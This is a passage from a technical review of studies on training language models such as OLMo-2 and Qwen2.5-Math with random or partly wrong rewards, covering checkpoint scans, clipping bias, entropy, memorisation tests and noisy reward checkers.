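| Checkpoint | Starting score (%) | Mean gain, correct rewards (points) | Mean gain, random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
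| Pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Mid-training, 5 billion tokens in | 13.5 | 85.9 | 26.8 |

Mao and colleagues call a checkpoint "dormant" if neither correct nor random rewards help, "receptive" if only correct rewards help, and "autodidactic", or self-taught, if random rewards help as well. The label "dormant" is a little confusing because they also use "dormant capability" for abilities that a model has but does not fully use, and a dormant checkpoint shows no sign of such abilities.

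Correct rewards became effective gradually and unevenly. Of the 100 correct-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints, 15 ended with scores between 16.5 and 20 per cent, and only two ended between 20 and 50. Models apparently tended either to get stuck after solving about a fifth of the problems or to solve most of them. One possible reason is that some templates are much easier than others. A breakdown of the scores by template would show whether they are.

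### Large gains and large losses in mid-training

The mean gain of 26.8 points, the largest at any of the 12 mid-training checkpoints, comes from four of the eight runs. Those four ended between 59 and 77.5 per cent, and the other four ended between 2.5 and 17.5 per cent. The table gives the random-reward results for all 12 checkpoints, with the mean changes calculated from the published final scores.

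| Tokens into mid-training (billions) | Starting score (%) | Mean change (points) | Runs that gained more than 10 points | Lowest and highest final scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.5 | +26.8 | 4 of 8 | 2.5, 77.5 |
| 9 | 19.0 | +3.6 | 2 of 8 | 0, 78.0 |
| 13 | 19.0 | −11.8 | 0 of 8 | 0, 20.0 |
| 17 | 19.5 | −8.3 | 0 of 8 | 2.0, 28.5 |
| 21 | 26.0 | +13.3 | 3 of 8 | 3.0, 89.5 |
| 26 | 23.5 | −8.8 | 0 of 8 | 0, 32.5 |
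| 30 | 15.5 | +1.0 | 2 of 8 | 0, 51.5 |
| 34 | 14.5 | +9.4 | 4 of 8 | 10.0, 40.5 |
| 38 | 21.0 | +1.5 | 2 of 8 | 0, 82.0 |
| 42 | 11.5 | +20.4 | 3 of 8 | 0.5, 81.5 |
| 47 | 18.5 | +3.4 | 2 of 8 | 0, 67.5 |
| 50 | 20.5 | −6.7 | 0 of 8 | 0, 23.5 |

Over all 96 runs, random rewards added 3.7 points on average. The mean gain exceeded ten points at only three checkpoints and was negative at four. Twenty-two runs gained more than ten points, but 27 fell to 5 per cent or lower from starting scores of at least 11.5 per cent.

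Random rewards added 1.3 points on average over the 200 pretraining runs, only 2.4 points less than in mid-training. The spread of gains differed much more. Only six of the 200 pretraining runs gained more than ten points, and none reached 50 per cent. Mao and colleagues compare the two phases by final score, which puts mid-training 17.3 points ahead under random rewards, but on average 14.9 points of that lead existed before any reinforcement learning.

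It is also unclear how much the mid-training checkpoints really differ. If every run had the same 23 per cent chance of gaining more than ten points, the counts in the table would vary this much a little less than one time in ten. With eight runs, even a count of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 37 per cent. The last checkpoint had no large gains in its first eight runs but three in 32.

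An earlier set of runs by Mao and colleagues provides a partial check on the scan. These runs used the same learning rate, group size and number of updates, but different seeds and a different batch of generated problems. At 5 billion tokens into mid-training, five random-reward runs gained an average of 8.9 points, compared with 26.8 in the scan. At 50 billion tokens, five runs gained an average of 13.8 points, whereas the scan's eight runs lost an average of 6.7. The earlier runs therefore gained more at the later checkpoint, the reverse of the scan. I think the scan is good evidence that random rewards can produce large gains from mid-training checkpoints, but poor evidence about which checkpoints are most likely to benefit.

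### Reachability

Mao and colleagues interpret these results through what they call reachability, the score that further training could bring a model to under stated limits. They define it as

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal A\in\mathfrak A}\ \mathbb E\big[J(\mathcal A_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

Here θ₀ is the starting checkpoint, 𝔄 the set of allowed training procedures, B the training budget and J the test score of the trained model. The expectation E averages over seeds, and the supremum is the best average that any allowed procedure can achieve. In the probe, 𝔄 contains only procedures that never use the answer key.

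Random-reward training is one such procedure, so its average result is a lower bound on reachability. Five billion tokens into mid-training, the eight runs averaged 40.3 per cent, so the estimated bound is about 40 per cent, even though the best run reached 77.5. At 13 billion tokens, random-reward training lowered the average from 19 to 7.3 per cent. That bound is useless because the model would have scored 19 per cent without the training.

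The definition therefore calls for averages, but the paper's plots of the three stages show the best run at each checkpoint. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the best run does not estimate the average or a ceiling. They also say they have proved that correct rewards gain at least as much as random ones, and that the three stages follow from this. However, their proof shows only that random rewards cannot beat the best procedure that ignores the answer key, which implies nothing about correct rewards. At the checkpoint 9 billion tokens into mid-training, three of the four correct-reward runs ended between 22.5 and 26.5 per cent, while one random-reward run reached 78 per cent.

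The idea that models with equal starting scores can improve by different amounts in training is still useful. The main example is a pair of pretraining checkpoints, at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens, which both start at 3.5 per cent. Under correct rewards, the best run from the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5 per cent and the best from the later one 55 per cent. The means were 5.3 and 31.1 per cent, and the later checkpoint did better with all four seeds. Four pairs are too few to reach conventional statistical significance, since the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.125.

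Both checkpoints averaged exactly 3.0 per cent after random-reward training, so random rewards did not reveal this difference. The example supports reachability in general, but not the use of random rewards to measure it. The equal starting scores may also be misleading. Ignoring everything after the first answer greatly raises the score at the end of pretraining, and might also show a difference between these two checkpoints before any reinforcement learning.

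### Other models and other tasks

Mao and colleagues repeated the experiment on four checkpoints each of OLMo-3 and SmolLM2, a smaller open model with 1.7 billion parameters. They did two runs with correct rewards and eight with random rewards per checkpoint. The table leaves out the two earliest SmolLM2 checkpoints, where no run exceeded 4 per cent with either reward.

| Checkpoint | Starting score (%) | Final scores, correct rewards (%) | Mean final score, random rewards (%) | Best random run (%) |
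|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 9.96 trillion tokens | 1.0 | 3.0, 1.0 | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| SmolLM2, 10.75 trillion tokens | 3.0 | 54.0, 78.0 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| OLMo-3, 34 billion tokens | 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-3, end of pretraining | 15.5 | 90.5, 93.5 | 8.3 | 15.0 |
| OLMo-3, 4.2 billion tokens into mid-training | 18.0 | 27.0, 97.0 | 14.1 | 35.5 |
| OLMo-3, 100 billion tokens into mid-training | 30.0 | 100.0, 100.0 | 47.7 | 90.0 |

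OLMo-3 goes through the stages in the same order as OLMo-2, but random rewards start to help later. At its last checkpoint, four of the eight random-reward runs gained more than ten points and the other four lost points. SmolLM2 never gets beyond the receptive stage.

The results on code fit the three stages less well. Mao and colleagues used MBPP, an existing set of short Python tasks, so this part of the study does not control for contamination. From the pretraining checkpoints, one run reached 11 per cent, but no other run with either reward exceeded 1.5 per cent. From the mid-training checkpoints, all 16 correct-reward runs reached at least 16.5 per cent, while three of 32 random-reward runs gained more than ten points. There was no clear receptive stage in between. Before reinforcement learning, the first mid-training checkpoint scored 7 per cent and the other three scored exactly zero,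 which looks more like a problem with output format than an inability to write code.

For the third task, a program invents eight people and places them in four cities. Some questions ask where a person lives. Others need two facts, such as who someone's teacher is and where that teacher lives. Correct rewards raised OLMo-2's score from 3 per cent to 97 and 97.5 per cent as early as 462 billion tokens, when its best result on the word problems was still 8.5 per cent.

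Mao and colleagues report that random rewards again produced larger gains at later checkpoints, which is true of the best runs but not of the averages.

| Tokens into mid-training (billions) | Starting score on lookup (%) | Mean after random rewards (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.0 | 18.2 | 81.0 |
| 13 | 66.0 | 39.8 | 79.5 |
| 26 | 49.5 | 18.4 | 35.0 |
| 50 | 46.5 | 39.4 | 81.0 |

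Random rewards lowered the average score at every mid-training checkpoint, and 27 of the 32 runs ended below their starting scores. Mao and colleagues define "autodidactic" using the average gain, so none of these checkpoints is autodidactic on lookup.

They also compare the stages with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains directly on worked solutions. Full solutions start to help at earlier checkpoints than solutions with the numbers masked out. This resembles the order in which correct and random rewards start to help, which would suggest that the order does not depend on GRPO. But the evidence is thin because the researchers had to recover the scores from an old figure, without results for individual seeds, and could not establish that the training budgets matched.

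### What the successful runs may have changed

OLMo-2's mid-training data included school-style word problems, among them the synthetic collection TinyGSM-MIND and the training part of GSM8K. The model had therefore been trained on the kind of problem Mao and colleagues tested it on, though almost certainly not the same problems. Their training and test sets can also share templates. Mid-training also changed the rest of the data and the learning-rate schedule, so the scan cannot show which of these changes led to the new response to random rewards.

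The model may have learned an answer format from this practice as well as a method. The prompts require the answer to follow four hash signs, as in GSM8K's solutions. The lookup prompts require the same marker, and the starting score on lookup rose from 9.5 to 55 per cent over the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training. Repeating mid-training from the same pretraining checkpoint without the word problems would show how much they matter.

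Better use of the required format cannot explain the large gains from random rewards, because it would also have raised the strict scores. Most of the runs that finished with a lenient score of 50 per cent or more had a strict score of zero. The highest strict score among them was 43 per cent, in a run with a lenient score of 78 per cent.

Even with lenient scoring, other changes in presentation could still affect the score, such as stopping after the first answer. But at 5 billion tokens into mid-training, ignoring any text after that answer barely changes the starting score. The response cap probably didn't cause the low score either, because nearly all of the untrained model's responses contained an answer marker or box, and the answer was usually wrong.

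One possible explanation is that the model often wrote the marker and a number before doing the calculation, and random updates may have weakened this habit, leaving more room for working. In two of the four successful runs at this checkpoint, the marker disappeared, and in a third it was missing from about half of the responses. But in the fourth, every response still had a marker. Reading responses from before and after training would test this explanation.

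The model evidently needed little help to solve these problems, since all four correct-reward runs from the same checkpoint reached at least 98.5 per cent after 500 updates. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that random rewards may only improve how reliably the model produces correct answers. They leave measuring pass@k, which would help to check this, to future work.

### Why the two experiments disagree

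The random-reward results on RandomCalculation and on the word problems seem to conflict, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Wu and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh problems | Expressions of 5 or 10 steps, often with long decimal answers | Short word problems from templates |
| Main model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OLMo-2 at 37 checkpoints |
| Random reward | Fair coin toss | Fair coin toss |
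| Correct reward | Graded by closeness | Right or wrong |
| Measure | Mean graded reward | Accuracy under lenient scoring |
| Random-reward runs | Apparently two | Eight per checkpoint, 32 at the last |
| Result of random rewards | Small, unstable gains at most | Mean changes from −11.8 to +26.8 points in mid-training |

The number of seeds alone could explain the disagreement. In both the OLMo-2 experiments and those of Wu and colleagues, random rewards gave no reliable improvement. The experiments differ only on whether random rewards can ever produce a large one. Even with OLMo-2's 23 per cent chance of a large gain in mid-training, two runs would both lack such a gain 59 per cent of the time.

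That chance may be an overestimate. In the exploratory sweep that Mao and colleagues used to choose their settings, about 11 per cent of runs gained more than ten points. At that rate, two runs would include no large gain almost 80 per cent of the time.

The type of problem is the other strong candidate explanation. OLMo-2 in mid-training could learn to solve nearly all the word problems within 500 updates, so it probably had considerable unused ability that random updates could bring out. A ten-step expression, by contrast, requires a long chain of precise calculations, and a change in the model's general approach can't make up for errors in them.

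The choice of model probably matters less than it first appears. Mao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with random rewards on meaningless questions inside a maths prompt, and four of eight runs gained more than ten points on the word problems. Wu and colleagues used a maths-specific Qwen model rather than this general-purpose one, but the result still makes a simple contrast between Qwen and OLMo unlikely.

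Some training settings could also contribute. Mao and colleagues updated the model after every problem. Averaging many problems in each update, as is common, would cancel more of the noise in random rewards and make a large jump in either direction less likely. Larger groups should in theory have a similar effect, but the evidence is mixed. In a small comparison, five of 15 runs with groups of four gained more than ten points, compared with none of 15 with groups of eight. In the much larger sweep, the two group sizes did almost equally well.

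The training questions can change the result, according to Mao and colleagues' summary of a 2026 study by Clay and colleagues. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math improved when it trained on maths questions. When it trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, it improved little on the MATH benchmark and got worse on AMC. MATH and AMC are established benchmarks, so the study does not show what would happen on fresh problems.

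The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to train both models on both kinds of problem with the same settings and at least 16 random-reward seeds each. If the true success rate is 23 per cent, the chance that none of 16 runs would show a large gain is less than 2 per cent. If both models improved on the word problems and neither on the long expressions, the type of problem would be the likely cause. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B also made occasional large gains on the long expressions, the 2025 experiment probably used too few seeds.

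## How random rewards can change a model

Random rewards carry no information about correctness, and the updates they produce cancel on average. Training with random rewards has still raised scores on MATH-500 and occasionally on fresh problems. The rival explanations that Gupta and Joshi list overlap. Clipping might push a model in a particular direction, and contamination might affect what that push strengthens, so both could be at work in the same run.

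### Clipping as a source of drift

When a fair coin toss decides the reward, a token is equally likely to get a positive advantage or a negative one of the same size. While the token's probability stays inside the clipping range, the resulting updates cancel over many tosses. Above the range, clipping removes the updates that would raise the probability further but keeps those that would lower it, so the average update lowers it. Below the range, the average update raises it.

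The limits are proportional to the token's old probability. With a threshold of 0.2, they are as follows.

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |

A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 has an upper clipping limit of 1.02. Since probabilities cannot exceed 1, clipping can limit decreases in the token's probability but not increases. The same is true of any token with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Each new batch of responses sets new limits around the current probabilities, so small increases can accumulate.

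Shao and colleagues use this asymmetry to explain how random rewards could make Qwen2.5-Math-7B reason in code more often, since clipping favours what the model already tends to write. Wu and colleagues apply the same argument to memorised answers, which the model also produces with high confidence.

Clipping only has an effect if the model has changed since it wrote the responses, so with a single update per batch, every token's ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped. Mao and colleagues made one update per group of responses and recorded how often any token's ratio left the range from 0.8 to 1.2. In an early set of 55 runs, this didn't happen in any of the 27,500 updates. Yet some of the random-reward runs made large gains, including one that rose from 16 to 85.5 per cent. In their later online runs, about 0.24 per cent of 434,000 updates had a token outside the range.

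Random rewards can therefore produce a large gain without clipping. Mao and colleagues point out that Shao and colleagues also report, in an appendix, occasional high-scoring runs without clipping. Clipping might still explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves so regularly, because a few successes without clipping don't show that success would be regular without it.

### Whether the bias is large enough

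Chen and colleagues argue that the clipping bias is too small to give the model a meaningful learning signal. For a response of L tokens with advantage A, the upper limit changes the objective by

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big(\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)-\rho_t\big)\,\mathbf{1}[\rho_t>1+\varepsilon]\,A$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 for a token above the limit and 0 for any other. Suppose a response has 500 tokens, one with a ratio of 1.25 and the rest with ratios close to 1. Clipping cuts that token's contribution from 1.25A to 1.2A, which changes a total of about 500A by 0.05A. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average size of this correction. The bound shrinks as clipping becomes rarer and as the updates become smaller.

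The proof is not decisive, because its bound may be very loose for a real model. The bound depends on the smallest probability that the model gives to any token, which cannot exceed 1/100,000 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A small bias can also matter if it always points the same way. Over n updates, the effect of a constant bias grows in proportion to n, while the effect of independent noise grows only with the square root of n. After 300 updates, a bias 6 per cent as large as a typical random step would have moved the model about as far as the noise.

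Training runs are better evidence. Chen and colleagues concluded from experiments on several model families that clipping bias could not account for the gains. Their conclusion agrees with the OLMo-2 runs in which no clipping occurred.

### Confidence and accuracy

Chen and colleagues find that clipping makes models more confident. They measure confidence with entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on a few responses. A model that gives one answer 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent has an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the split is 90 and 10 per cent, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

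A common first-order estimate of how one update changes the entropy H is

$$H_{\text{new}}-H_{\text{old}}\approx-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y),\,A(y)\big)$$

where π_old(y) is the probability of response y before the update. Rewarding mostly probable responses lowers entropy, and rewarding mostly improbable ones raises it. Random rewards are unrelated to probability, so the formula predicts no change. Chen and colleagues nevertheless observed that entropy changed with clipping. The estimate leaves out clipping and second-order effects, and their fuller calculation shows that clipping lowers entropy.

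Greater confidence does not always improve accuracy. Raising the probability of the example's 70 per cent answer to 90 per cent helps if that answer is right, but if it is wrong, the chance of a right answer falls from 30 to 10 per cent. Under greedy decoding, which Mao and colleagues used for testing, extra confidence has no effect unless it changes which token is most probable. Chen and colleagues also conclude that lower entropy alone is not enough to improve performance.

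Their own explanation is that random rewards harm accurate models less, because such models write fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. For example, in a group of 16 responses with 8 right, correct rewards give each right response a centred reward of 0.5, for a total push of 4 towards right answers. With 15 right, each gets 1/16, for a total of about 0.94. Random rewards give an average total of 0 in both cases, so the accurate model loses less when they replace correct rewards.

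This explanation may account for why random rewards seldom ruin a strong model, but some further cause is needed to explain why the model would improve. The calculation also gives 0.94 for a group with only one right response, since correct rewards have little to reinforce there either. The explanation fits poorly with OLMo-2, which made some very large gains from a starting score of 13.5 per cent.

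Chen and colleagues tested models of 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Their gains in Llama and QwQ are evidence against an explanation based only on Qwen-Math's training data. However, the experiments focus on MATH-500, so they do not rule out recall as tests on fresh problems would. The results also differ from those of Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, whose Llama models improved little or got worse. The differences may come from the particular models and settings, or from chance variation in a small number of runs.

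### The search for stored answers

Clipping may explain why random rewards change a model, but it doesn't show whether the change strengthens methods or memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* searched for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B by comparing the original model with versions that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards.

The first measurement was perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a model. An answer's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and about 1.1 if it gives every token a probability of 0.9. During 150 steps of training with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose, but both rose in Llama and OLMo.

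The researchers interpret this as a shift from reasoning to memory. But a model that became better at solving the problems would also give the right answers a higher probability. RLVR does not train a model to predict the wording of its prompts, so some loss of that ability is unsurprising. The measurements also come from runs with incorrect rewards, which may not change the model in the same way as random rewards.

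The researchers then used activation patching, replacing the original model's activations at a chosen layer with those of the trained model and measuring how much of the trained model's accuracy this restored. Patching the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research links to stored knowledge, restored more accuracy than patching the attention heads. Recovery stayed high up to layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.

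*Spurious Rewards Paradox* interprets layers 18 to 20 as triggering the retrieval of a memorised answer, and the layers from 21 onwards as adapting the model's internal state to it. As evidence, it reports that the contribution of two feed-forward components peaked at layers 21 and 22 in Qwen but rose steadily through the layers in Llama. It also reports that scaling the activity of selected neurons up and down could strengthen or suppress the gains on contaminated benchmarks while leaving general reasoning intact.

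The interventions are good evidence that these parts of the network contribute to the new correct answers. They are weaker evidence that these parts retrieve stored answers, because layers that activated a sound method would restore the same answers. Recovery was also high in earlier layers, so the main evidence that layers 18 to 20 have a special role is the drop in recovery after them. The lack of recovery in Llama is not very informative, because spurious rewards had improved Llama little, leaving little to recover.

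Their test with incomplete questions is more direct. After training, the model also did better on partial versions of the MATH-500 problems it had newly solved. The researchers found no clear improvement of this kind on LiveMathBench. A method for solving the full problem should help less when essential information is missing, so the contrast favours recall. However, part of the MATH-500 improvement may come from selection, since the newly solved problems include only those on which the model had already done better.

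Accuracy rose slightly even on LiveMathBench, which the researchers treat as free of leaks. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers suggest that training improved the format of the answers or brought out existing abilities. The main study supporting memorisation as the explanation therefore still allows for a small gain without it.

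Generated arithmetic problems could test the proposed retrieval circuit. If the selected neurons only retrieve benchmark answers, scaling them should not change accuracy on fresh problems of similar difficulty. If scaling did change accuracy on those problems, the neurons would have a more general function.

### Why updates that average to zero still matter

An average of zero does not mean that the model stays where it started. Let S_i be the gradient of the log-probability of response i, that is, the direction in which a change of weights makes the response more likely. Without clipping, the GRPO gradient for a group of G responses is

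$$\hat g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_iS_i$$

Swapping every 0 and 1 in a set of fair coin tosses gives an equally likely set and reverses every advantage. The average of ĝ is therefore zero. Mao and colleagues show that its covariance, which describes the size and direction of the random steps, is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{a_G}{G}F,\qquad a_G=1-2^{1-G}$$

Here F is the Fisher matrix, the average of S_iS_iᵀ over the model's responses. It is large in directions where a small change in the weights greatly changes the probabilities of those responses. The factor a_G is the average squared advantage, which is 0 in a group whose tosses all agree (probability 2^(1−G)) and 1 in every other group.

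| Group size G | Chance that all tosses agree | a_G | a_G/G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.219 |
| 8 | 1/128 | 0.992 | 0.124 |

For the same model and prompt, the variance is 1.76 times as large with groups of four as with groups of eight, so a typical random step is about a third larger. That could make big changes more common with small groups, although the experiments on group size gave mixed results.

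A model with a single adjustable weight z shows how such steps can add up. Suppose the model writes out its working with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The Fisher matrix is then the single number p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95. With groups of four and a learning rate of 1, the random steps in z have a standard deviation of 0.23 at p = 0.5 and 0.10 at p = 0.95.

If the steps kept their initial size, 100 updates from p = 0.5 would give z a standard deviation of about 2.3. A run one standard deviation from the start would write out its working 91 or 9 per cent of the time. The actual spread is somewhat smaller because the steps shrink as p moves away from 0.5. The shrinking steps also make a run slow to leave either extreme. If writing out the working leads to right answers, some runs improve a lot and others get much worse. The random-reward runs from OLMo-2's mid-training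 checkpoints show a similar mixture of large gains and collapses.

The average behaviour can change too. For a smooth measure of behaviour f and a small learning rate η, the expected change after one update is approximately

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f\;\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)\big)$$

where ∇²f describes how f curves around the current weights. The result can be positive or negative. In the one-weight example, taking f to be p, it is positive below p = 0.5 and negative above it. A habit that appears in 20 per cent of responses becomes slightly more common on average, while one that appears in 80 per cent becomes slightly less common. Without clipping, the average effect in this example is a weak pull towards an even split, the opposite of strengthening the dominant habit.

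Real training departs from these formulas. Mao and colleagues excluded the least probable tokens when sampling, and their optimiser rescaled each update using earlier gradients, so the actual steps may not average exactly to zero. Greedy accuracy also changes in jumps rather than smoothly. The calculation still shows that the random steps depend on the model and its prompts, even though the rewards do not.

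### Two checkpoints trained on the same responses

Mao and colleagues' experiment with stored responses tests how the model contributes to this effect. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, each wrote a set of responses. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on both sets, with the same coin tosses and the same initial adapter weights. They repeated this 16 times, for 64 runs in total.

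| Checkpoint that wrote the responses | Checkpoint trained on them | Starting score (%) | Mean gain (points) | Runs that gained more than 10 points | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0 of 16 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 3 of 16 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2 of 16 | 14.0 |
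| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 6 of 16 | 57.0 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set of responses. Both checkpoints trained on the same responses with the same rewards, so differences in the number of wrong responses rewarded by chance cannot explain this. The explanation based on model accuracy therefore needs another factor, although it may help to explain why the mid-training responses gave larger gains. Clipping cannot explain the result either, because the training rule in this experiment did not use it.

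The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. With the pretraining responses, the mid-training checkpoint gained more in six of the 16 pairs and less in nine. The 95 per cent interval for its average lead is −5.1 to 14.8 points. With the mid-training responses, the interval is 3.3 to 19.0 points, but the researchers' planned test of the paired gains was not significant.

Only one of the six planned tests remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It compared how far the two checkpoints' scores moved, in either direction, when both trained on the pretraining responses. The mid-training checkpoint's score moved by 13.6 points on average and the other's by 1.75. The other checkpoint's low starting score exaggerates this contrast, because it started at 2.5 per cent and could not fall by more than 2.5 points, while losses made up about a third of the mid-training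 checkpoint's total movement.

Scoring only the first answer removes that limit, because it gives the pretraining checkpoint a much higher starting score. The two checkpoints' scores then moved in opposite directions on both sets of responses. On the mid-training responses, the pretraining checkpoint's average fell to 21.2 per cent and the mid-training checkpoint's rose to 39.3 per cent. This scoring rule is only a diagnostic, but the result supports the main claim that the same random training can affect different models differently.

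### Training on meaningless questions

The prompts also matter. Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2's last mid-training checkpoint with random rewards on five kinds of input and tested it on the usual word problems. Four kinds kept the usual prompt template, which includes an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the fifth consisted entirely of random tokens. The starting score, measured separately, was 20.5 per cent.

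| Training input | Runs | Mean final score (%) | Best final score (%) | Gained more than 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 32 | 14.0 | 78.0 | 3 | 15 |
| Word problems with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6 | 55.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated exam questions in the maths template | 16 | 23.3 | 86.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens in the maths template | 32 | 17.5 | 68.5 | 4 | 8 |
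| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4 | 23.0 | 0 | 0 |

The model could improve greatly even when its training contained no meaningful maths questions. With random tokens inside the template, its best run rose to 68.5 per cent. Without the template, every score recorded during training stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent.

The template clearly made the model less stable, but it is less clear whether it made improvement more likely. With random tokens in the template, 16 of the 32 runs changed by more than ten points, compared with none of the 32 runs without the template. Such a difference would be very unlikely by chance. However, 12 of the 16 changes were losses, and the difference between four gains with the template and none without it is compatible with chance (p = 0.125).

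The runs without the template were stable even though, by one measure, their adapter weights moved slightly further from the starting point than those of the runs with the template (2.30 on average, compared with 2.10). The updates apparently changed the weights in directions that had little effect on the word problems, as one would expect if the prompts determine which responses the updates affect.

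Mao and colleagues suggest that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which random updates can then reinforce. A simpler possibility is that the template matters because the test also uses it. Training with the template changes how the model responds to prompts that open like those in the test, while training on random tokens alone changes its responses to quite different prompts. Using a template with a non-mathematical instruction in both training and testing would help to separate the two explanations. Reading the training responses would also show whether the model invents arithmetic problems when the question makes no sense.

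The researchers repeated both random-token conditions on two other models, with eight runs each. Qwen2.5-7B's final scores ranged from 0 to 91.5 per cent with the template and from 43 to 51 per cent without it. Llama-3.1-8B started at 25.5 per cent. With the template, one run reached 64 per cent and three fell to 3 per cent or lower. Without it, the scores ranged from 9 to 31.5 per cent, so a substantial loss does not always require the template.

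### Narrow and broad sets of prompts

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and broad sets of meaningful prompts. Each reward was a random number between 0 and 1 rather than the result of a coin toss. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the narrow set was 100 maths problems and the broad set was 10,000 prompts from chatbot conversations. Only the maths problems gave clear gains.

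Entropy stayed low during training on the maths problems, but during training on the conversations it jumped at the first step and stayed high. Clay and colleagues argue that repeated training on a few maths problems strengthens the model's most likely answers, which helps if these are usually right. They think random rewards on many kinds of prompt encourage every sort of response and erode what the model has learned.

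A similar comparison on OLMo 3 used a broad and a narrow training set. The broad set mixed maths, code and instruction-following, and after about 400 steps the fine-tuned model's scores collapsed in all the areas tested. The narrow set contained 100 maths prompts. Training on it reduced entropy slightly, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86 to about 32 per cent. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell only from about 65 to 62 per cent, and instruction-following from about 79 to 77.

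The GSM8K result is hard to reconcile with any account in which random rewards help a model that is already accurate. It also weakens the claim by Clay and colleagues that narrow training helps when the model already favours right answers. One possible explanation is that the 100 training problems were much harder than GSM8K, so the model's usual answers to them were wrong. Measuring its accuracy on those problems would test this.

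The comparison shows that the choice of prompts can change the result, but not which feature of the prompts is responsible. The narrow sets have fewer prompts, more repetition and a single subject, and for Qwen the broad set contains ordinary conversation instead of maths. Training on 10,000 different maths problems would separate the effect of subject from that of repetition. Clay and colleagues also do not report repeating these runs with other seeds, which matters because random-reward results vary so much.

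Another of their experiments shows why the starting model matters. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5 per cent of the time before training and 99.9 per cent afterwards, while Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5 per cent and reached only 10 per cent. Models that had first learned to avoid the quotation never produced it, so they received no reward and did not improve. These rewards were informative, but random rewards have a similar limit because they can directly reinforce only responses that the model writes.

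### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible in their weaker forms. Random updates can change a model substantially even without clipping, and clipping can push the changes in a particular direction when the software makes several updates per batch. Depending on the model and the prompt, these changes may strengthen a sound method, a memorised answer or a harmful habit.

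One cause probably does not explain every gain. Large gains have occurred without clipping and on fresh problems, so neither clipping nor memorized benchmark answers can be necessary. High initial accuracy does not guarantee a gain, since OLMo 3 got much worse on a benchmark where it started at 86 per cent.

Random drift does not fully explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved. Drift should produce scattered results, as it does in OLMo-2, but Shao and colleagues saw this model improve on MATH-500 under several reward probabilities. Clipping could have pushed the model in a consistent direction, or the model could have started in such a poor state that most changes improved it. Removing the chat template or adding meaningless text raises its score by about 20 points without any training, so the second explanation deserves at least as much attention as the first.

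If clipping causes the regular gains, they should disappear when the software makes only one update per batch. If the poor starting state causes them, they should survive that change but largely disappear when training and testing use a prompt that already works well. Memorised answers could contribute in either case, because a better prompt can bring out a memorised answer as easily as it can bring out a sound method.

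## Testing rewards that are partly wrong

Random and inverted rewards are extreme cases. Most checkers are usually right but make particular kinds of mistakes. Synthetic arithmetic is useful for studying those mistakes because the researcher knows every answer, and so can change some rewards by a chosen rule, train a model on the altered rewards, and still measure its true accuracy.

### False positives and false negatives

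The false positive rate α is the share of wrong answers that receive the reward, and the false negative rate β is the share of right answers that don't.

The share of rewards that go to wrong answers depends on the model's accuracy as well as on α and β. Suppose α is 20 per cent, β is 10 per cent and the model gets 20 of 100 answers right. Then 18 right answers and 16 wrong ones earn the reward, so nearly half of the rewards go to wrong answers. If the model gets 80 right, 72 right answers and 4 wrong ones earn the reward, and the share falls to about 5 per cent.

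The errors of rule-based maths checkers are mostly false negatives, but language models used as checkers can produce many false positives as well as many false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite one with 33.6 per cent false positives and 16.2 per cent false negatives on MATH-500. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives rates of 53 per cent for false positives and 23.3 per cent for false negatives for a model that scores code.

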